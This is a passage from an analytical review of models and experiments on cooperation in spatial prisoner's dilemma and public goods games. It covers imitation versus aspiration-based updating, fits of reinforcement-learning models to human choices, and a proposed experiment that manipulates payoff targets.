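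Both stages appear on a small scale when a lone defector sits in a large block of cooperators. With r = 0.03, the defector earns 4.12, while each cooperator next to it earns 2.97 and has three other neighbours who earn 4. At u = 4, each of these cooperators picks the defector as its model 35% of the time, which is more often than if it chose at random. Once one of them becomes a defector, the two defectors have only three cooperating neighbours each and earn 3.09. The cooperators next to them now pick a defector only about 1% of the time, because their cooperating neighbours earn more, at 4.

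Wang and Perc also found that cooperation recovered better when it initially fell further. Greater selectivity causes both, since it favours defectors when they are the highest earners and clustered cooperators afterwards, so the finding doesn't show that the fall itself helps.

### When players inherit their selectivity

To see whether selectivity would evolve by itself, Perc and Wang gave each player its own value of u instead of dividing the players into two groups. They drew these values from a normal distribution, which in one example had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.167. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied the neighbour's u.

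Within a few hundred rounds, almost all players had the same value. Cooperation again fell and then recovered to about the level found when everyone has u = 1. The test therefore supports selectivity, but, as Perc and Wang acknowledge, it doesn't reproduce the half-and-half mixture that did best in the main simulations.

They conclude that natural selection favours an intermediate value of u. But players can only copy values already present in the population, so it can't become more selective than its most selective initial member. If the final value is close to 1, as the level of cooperation suggests, it is three standard deviations above the initial mean. The outcome may then be due more to the limited range of starting values than to an intermediate value being optimal.

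The paper also describes the model inconsistently. In the text, u is a property of the player who is choosing whom to copy, but the printed formula multiplies each neighbour's payoff by that neighbour's own u. If the simulations followed the formula, players with a high u and a positive payoff would be copied more often simply because of their u, and the rule itself would cause part of the evolution towards selectivity.

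### Populations of imitators and self-evaluators

Players can also differ in their update rules. Zhou and colleagues examined all 112 connected networks of six players and calculated how large the reward for mutual cooperation must be for cooperation to become the more common strategy. This threshold could change among imitators when just one player responded differently to payoff differences, but it stayed the same among self-evaluators even when all six did.

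Combining self-evaluation with imitation in a well-mixed population helps cooperation, because self-evaluators keep reintroducing cooperators for imitators to copy. In the earlier game with b = 3 and c = 1, each update can use self-evaluation with a fixed probability and ordinary imitation otherwise. With an aspiration of 1 for everyone who self-evaluates and K = 1 for imitation, the cooperation level at which switches in each direction balance is zero under pure imitation, 13% when a tenth of updates are self-evaluation, 33% when half are, and 40% when all are.

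*Cooperation guided by the coexistence of imitation dynamics and aspiration dynamics* (2017) reports that, in a structured population, cooperation is lowest when a moderate share of players self-evaluate and the rest imitate. If players can also change their update rule, one rule eventually takes over the population, and the final level of cooperation depends on which rule it is. Self-evaluation is most likely to take over when the aspiration level is moderate.

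Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, attributes the decline in such mixtures to self-evaluators breaking up the clusters that imitating cooperators need. Takesue found the same pattern using the simplified payoffs on a lattice of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. At an aspiration of A = 0.5 per neighbour, adding self-evaluators reduced cooperation mostly among the imitators. In many cases, the mixed population cooperated less than the weighted average of the cooperation levels in the two pure populations.

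A single defector shows how this can happen. Suppose b = 1.05 and the defector has five cooperating neighbours, so it earns 5.25. If it imitates, it may copy a cooperator deeper in the cluster who earns 7. If it self-evaluates, it needs only 4 to be satisfied, so it will almost certainly keep defecting, and imitators who earn less may copy it.

A small share of self-evaluators can therefore considerably reduce cooperation among imitators while adding little cooperation of their own. As their share rises, there are fewer imitators to affect, and more of the players who earn little from mutual defection try cooperating. This is why a moderate mixture can produce less cooperation than either pure population.

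Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, provide further evidence that clusters are the deciding factor. Their non-imitators compare their payoff with what the other strategy would have earned, instead of with an aspiration. In a well-mixed population, cooperation rises with the share of these players when T is above 1. On a square lattice, an even mixture of imitators and non-imitators cooperates less than either pure population when T is between 0.8 and 1.03. Above about 1.04, imitators can no longer sustain cooperation, and a population without them always cooperates most. Mixing the rules thus harms cooperation only when imitators alone could sustain it.

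Most of the harmful range on the square lattice lies outside the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting against a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating only if T is above 1. On a triangular lattice, the range is 0.95 to 1.25, so more of it lies above 1. Amaral and Javarone also found the decline in cooperation on random and scale-free networks.

Self-evaluators with low aspirations can instead help imitators cooperate. In Takesue's model, a self-evaluating cooperator with two cooperating neighbours is almost certain to stop cooperating at an aspiration level of A = 0.5, but almost certain to continue at A = 0.1. This stability matters most when frequent mutations break up the imitators' clusters. When each player had a 10% chance per round of adopting a random strategy, adding self-evaluators with low aspirations raised cooperation among imitators too. Cooperation in the mixed population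 was often more than 10 percentage points above the weighted average.

Self-evaluators with very high aspirations don't give imitators this support. About half of them are cooperating at any moment, but they switch too often to be stable cooperating neighbours.

### Players who weigh both kinds of information

A single player can also use both its own aspiration and a neighbour's payoff. *Evolution of cooperation in prisoner's dilemma game* (2022) combines them in one update rule for a spatial population, with a parameter α that sets the balance. For each aspiration level, some value of α produces the most cooperation. According to the paper, this is because the right balance helps cooperators form clusters and limits the spread of defectors with high payoffs.

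A simple example suggests how this could work. Suppose everyone aspires to a total payoff of 2.4, and players compare their payoff with a benchmark that is three-quarters their own aspiration and one-quarter a neighbour's payoff. A cooperator who earns 3 beside a defector earning 4.4 has a benchmark of 2.9, so it is satisfied, whereas under ordinary imitation it would probably copy the defector. A defector who earns 1.1 beside a cooperator earning 3 has a benchmark of 2.55, so it is dissatisfied and may switch. Including the player's own aspiration in the benchmark keeps the cooperator from copying a successful defector while leaving the unsuccessful defector dissatisfied.

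This protection is missing when separate groups of players use the two rules. Imitators then respond to successful defectors regardless of how well they are doing themselves, while satisfied self-evaluators ignore more successful cooperators. Under the combined rule, raising the aspiration level over part of the range studied increased the highest level of cooperation that players could reach and widened the range of α that worked best, though it lowered the best value of α.

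## Do people in experiments imitate, and do high aspirations make them defect?

Greed has different effects in different models because dissatisfied players do different things. It therefore matters whether real people copy neighbours who earn more than they do, and whether a disappointing payoff makes them change strategy. Experiments suggest that people copy a little when they can see what others earn. The evidence on disappointment is harder to interpret because hardly any experiments have separated it from other motives.

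### People on lattices and networks

In the usual experiment, each participant occupies a site on a virtual lattice. Every round, they make a single choice to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours, and then see what each neighbour did and earned. The experimenters pay participants according to their total earnings.

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues ran this experiment with 400 students in groups of 16 (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010). Grujić, Fosco and colleagues placed 169 volunteers on a single lattice (*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, 2010). Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 people, placing 625 on a lattice and 604 on an irregular network (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012).

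| | Neighbours | T, R, P, S | Cooperation at first | Cooperation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 40, 30, 10, 0 cents | 70% | Still falling after 25 rounds |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 10, 7, 0, 0 cents | Above 50% | About 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4 (lattice) or 2–16 (network) | 10, 7, 0, 0 points | About 60% | About 30% |

All three teams also ran a version in which players got new neighbours every round. Keeping the same neighbours made little difference to cooperation in the long run, though it should have made cooperation last longer if clusters of cooperators protected one another, as they do in the lattice models. The lattice and the irregular network also gave nearly identical results.

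When Grujić and colleagues simulated players who always copied their highest-earning neighbour, using the same lattice and payoffs as in the experiment, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, never near the 20% that people reached.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted that the structure of the network wouldn't affect cooperation. Its simulated players respond to their neighbours' actions but ignore their neighbours' earnings, and cooperation falls to a low but nonzero level on any network.

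Networks may still help people cooperate under more favourable payoffs. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) describes earlier work by David Rand and colleagues, who proposed that a fixed network sustains cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts's own experiment met this condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, but produced 30% to 40% cooperation instead of the expected 45% to 60%. They suggest that the ratio may need to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin.

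### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

At first sight, people in the experiments seem to copy each other a lot. In the first rounds of the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, 62% of choices matched the rule "do what the highest earner among you and your neighbours did". The share of choices that broke the rule then shrank by about 4% per round, from 38% to roughly 15% by round 25.

But there are only two choices, so a player who picks at random will match the rule half the time. If 38% of choices broke the rule by chance, about 38% more matched it by chance, which leaves only 24% as real imitation. Traulsen and colleagues built this correction into their simulations, which reproduced the decline in cooperation. With so many random choices, it hardly mattered whether the simulated players kept the same neighbours.

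The later rise in apparent imitation is also ambiguous. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found that the highest earner was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. The share of apparent imitation was almost identical to the share of defection.

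A better test is to shuffle the players' positions on the lattice while keeping each player's sequence of choices. Shuffled players can't have imitated their new neighbours, so any match with the imitation rule is due to chance. In the reanalysis, real players matched the rule slightly but significantly more often than shuffled ones. In the experiment with 169 volunteers, the difference wasn't significant, and nobody reported copying the best neighbour in the questionnaire afterwards. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that payoff differences between neighbours didn't predict a player's next choice.

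Traulsen and colleagues found that players were more likely to switch when a neighbour with the other strategy was further ahead. They fitted the Fermi function and got a selection intensity of 1.2. If this is per euro, a player copies a neighbour who is 40 cents ahead about 62% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' lattice model, a lead that is equally large relative to the reward for mutual cooperation would make copying practically certain.

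Grujić and Lenaerts tested imitation more directly by hiding the neighbours' earnings from some players. Groups of 16 played 50 rounds on a lattice, with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. All 144 participants saw what their neighbours did, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds in both conditions.

The two conditions differed in which players switched. According to the fitted equation, a player whose payoff equals the neighbours' switches about 29% of the time in either condition. If the neighbours are 10 points ahead, this rises to 44% for players who can see the earnings and 35% for those who can't.

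The players behind the second figure could not see their neighbours' earnings, yet they still switched more often when the payoff gap was larger. This is probably because the gap reflects what the neighbours did and how little the player earned. About two fifths of the relationship between payoff gaps and switching appears even without visible earnings. In experiments that always show earnings, such as that of Traulsen and colleagues, some of what looks like imitation may have the same cause.

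The remaining effect is the best evidence for imitation in a spatial dilemma, but it has two weaknesses. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that players who see a neighbour get ahead might be reacting emotionally rather than deciding to copy. They also treat each of about 7,200 choices as a separate data point, although the choices came from only nine groups whose members influenced one another. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

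### When public goods players can see each other's earnings

Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, compared 122 versions of the public goods game from 71 studies with 5,565 participants. Contributions were about 12 percentage points lower when players saw what each group member earned, after adjusting for other feedback, group size and how much of each contribution came back to the contributor. In games where less than 70% came back, which include most of the usual designs, the gap was 17 to 18 points. Showing what each member contributed raised contributions by about 6 points.

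This is what imitation would produce, since the lowest contributor in a group always earns the most. Fiala and Suetens found a similar pattern in market experiments, where firms colluded less when they saw one another's profits. But they mention two other possible explanations: seeing earnings may put people in a more selfish frame of mind, or it may make them notice inequality and lose the will to contribute.

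The comparison is also between studies that differ in other ways. Only about 13 of the versions showed individual earnings. Without adjustments, the difference across all the games was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

### Does a disappointing payoff make people switch?

In most experiments, players' responses to their own payoffs are hard to distinguish from their responses to other people's choices. With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns 7n and a defector earns 10n, so a cooperator who switches to defection after a bad round may be disappointed with the payoff or retaliating against neighbours who defected.

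Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two by varying what players saw. The 616 participants played nine rounds in groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.6. Some groups saw only their own earnings, some only their groupmates' contributions, some both and some neither. Players never saw their groupmates' earnings, so they could not copy the top earner.

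Contributions fell faster among players who saw only their own earnings than among those who saw only others' contributions. The difference was 1.7 percentage points per round, or about 14 points by the ninth round. So people respond to their own payoffs, and in this game that reduces cooperation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin interpret the faster decline as confused players learning that contributing costs them money.

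*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* further supports this view. Participants moved towards the choice that earned them most even when their groupmates were computers playing at random, so they had nobody to punish or treat fairly and nothing to gain by copying.

These results show that players learn from their own payoffs, but not that an aspiration level controls this learning. A player might gradually shift towards whichever action has paid better, without any threshold that separates good payoffs from bad ones.

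The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues allows a rough check because some players had no neighbours with a different strategy to copy. Defectors surrounded by defectors earned 40 cents and switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators earned 120 cents and switched to defection 28% of the time. Pure imitators would never switch in either position. If players instead switched because they earned less than an aspiration of, say, 80 cents, the defectors should have switched far more often than the cooperators.

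The check is rough because it includes only 45 cases of cooperators among cooperators, compared with 1,400 of defectors among defectors. Those cooperators may also have been content with 120 cents and still wanted the 160 they could get by defecting. That would be greed in the everyday sense, but it isn't the mechanism in the models, where a satisfied player keeps its strategy.

### Moody conditional cooperation

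Grujić, Fosco and colleagues found a pattern they call moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected are unlikely to cooperate, and having more cooperative neighbours either makes no difference or makes them slightly less likely to do so. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players responded to their neighbours in this way. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks.

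The pattern fits learning from payoffs. Players with more cooperating neighbours earn a higher payoff, whether they cooperated or defected, and become more inclined to repeat their last choice. The pattern fits less well with Lim and Wittek's rule that satisfied players defect and dissatisfied ones cooperate. Under that rule, cooperators with many cooperating neighbours should be the most likely to start defecting, but they are the least likely.

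Reciprocity could also explain why cooperators respond to their neighbours. If so, the response should disappear when neighbours change every round, because rewarding or punishing them would then be pointless. Someone who learns from payoffs should respond either way. In the 169-player experiment, the pattern changed greatly when neighbours were new each round, but Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed and new neighbours in the data from the 400 students.

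### Fitting aspiration models to behaviour

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, asked whether players who know nothing about their neighbours could produce the moody pattern. Their simulated players, much like Macy and Flache's, learn by reinforcement from satisfying and disappointing payoffs. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, averaged over four neighbours, and players do the opposite of what they intend 20% of the time.

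The table gives the chance that a player cooperates next if it previously intended to cooperate half the time. The values follow from the paper's formulas with a payoff sensitivity of 0.4.

| Last round | Aspiration of 0.5 | Aspiration of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, as did all four neighbours | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated, but no neighbour did | 44% | 30% |
| Defected, as did all four neighbours | 44% | 61% |
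| Defected, while all four neighbours cooperated | 22% | 25% |

At an aspiration of 0.5, defection always satisfies players because it earns at least 1. Every defection therefore strengthens the habit of defecting, which explains why people cooperate less after they have defected. (In the simulations, players who have just defected also tend to have a lower intention to cooperate to begin with, so the gap is wider than in the table.) At an aspiration of 2, mutual defection disappoints players, and a defector among defectors becomes more likely to cooperate than a cooperator among defectors, which is the opposite of what people do.

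Ezaki and colleagues found that the human pattern appears when the aspiration lies between 0 (the payoff for being exploited) and 1 (the payoff for mutual defection). This is below the range in which two such learners settle on cooperation. If this account is right, people in these experiments keep defecting because mutual defection is good enough for them, and greed plays little part.

The paper matches a pattern but doesn't estimate aspirations from data. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) does estimate them, using the choices of 200 students in Japan. The students played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game in groups of four. Half of them kept the same partners throughout, and half had new ones each round. Horita and colleagues fitted four models to the choices. In the scores below,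 lower is better; a closer fit lowers the score and extra parameters raise it.

| Model | Dilemma, same partners | Dilemma, new partners | Public goods, same partners | Public goods, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Aspiration learning | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Learning without an aspiration | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

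Aspiration learning did well, but the fitted aspiration was below the lowest payoff a player could get. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator got that lowest payoff, 10 yen, while mutual cooperation earned 40. Every outcome therefore satisfies the modeled player and reinforces their last choice, with higher payoffs reinforcing it more. A model with no aspiration level, in which the payoffs from a choice make it more attractive, fitted better in three of the four cases.

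So the fit supports learning from payoffs, but provides no evidence that people switch because they fall short of an aspiration. It also can't show whether people imitate, because none of the four models involves copying higher earners.

The learning models may also have an advantage unrelated to payoffs. They use each player's history, so they can distinguish people who mostly cooperate from people who mostly defect. The two conditional models use only the previous round. This would explain why the learning models did especially well in the prisoner's dilemma with new partners, where players hardly responded to one another.

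A rival model by Giulio Cimini and Angel Sánchez also uses aspirations, but its players know how many neighbours cooperated and learn how strongly to respond. The model matches human behaviour when aspirations are in the higher range, between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Ezaki and colleagues object that the moody pattern is built into that model, because the pattern appears whenever players cooperate at all. The inferred aspiration level therefore depends heavily on what the modeller assumes people are learning.

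### An experiment that would test the claim

Players in these experiments were not given a target or asked what payoff would satisfy them. A limited search found no experiment that raises aspirations in a social dilemma and measures whether cooperation falls. Existing designs would need only small changes to test this.

This example uses the payoffs from Traulsen and colleagues, with four neighbours per player. A cooperator earns 30 cents for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns the same plus 40 cents. The experimenter randomly assigns each group a target for every round and tells players after each round whether they reached it. The last column gives this report's own calculation of the share of cooperators at which equal numbers of players switch to cooperation and to defection, if players strictly follow win-stay-lose-shift and get new neighbours every round.

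| Target | Cooperating neighbours a cooperator needs | Cooperating neighbours a defector needs | Cooperation under win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 cents | 3 | 2 | 38% |
| 125 cents | Impossible | 3 | 44% |

If dissatisfied players imitate instead, cooperation should decline at all three targets when neighbours change. With fixed neighbours on a large lattice, cooperation should be highest at the 80-cent target. Along a straight border between the two strategies, cooperators earn 90 cents and are satisfied, so they keep cooperating, while the defectors opposite earn 70 cents and are dissatisfied. At 125 cents, no cooperator is satisfied, so this protection disappears. Raising the target from 80 to 125 cents on a fixed lattice therefore directly tests the claim about greed. Under Lim and Wittek's rule, the same change would push cooperation towards 100%,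 because cooperators would never be satisfied enough to defect.

People also switch for no apparent reason about a quarter of the time, which would make these differences harder to see. The experimenter should therefore compare individual choices as well as overall cooperation. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 90 cents under every target, which meets a target of 80 but not one of 125. The neighbours' behaviour and the temptation to defect are also the same in both cases, so if such players switch more often under the higher target, the target must be the cause.

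Experimenters can find out what dissatisfied players do next by showing neighbours' earnings to only half the groups, as Grujić and Lenaerts did. Imitators should switch towards the higher earner's strategy when they can see the earnings, while self-evaluators should switch equally often in both conditions.

Players must not earn a bonus for reaching the target. If they earned extra money for reaching 80 cents, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours would gain both the usual 40 cents and the bonus by defecting, so the bonus would raise payoff greed along with aspirations. But people may ignore a target that earns them nothing, so the experimenter should also ask players how satisfied they are after each round, to check that a higher target makes the same payoff less satisfying.
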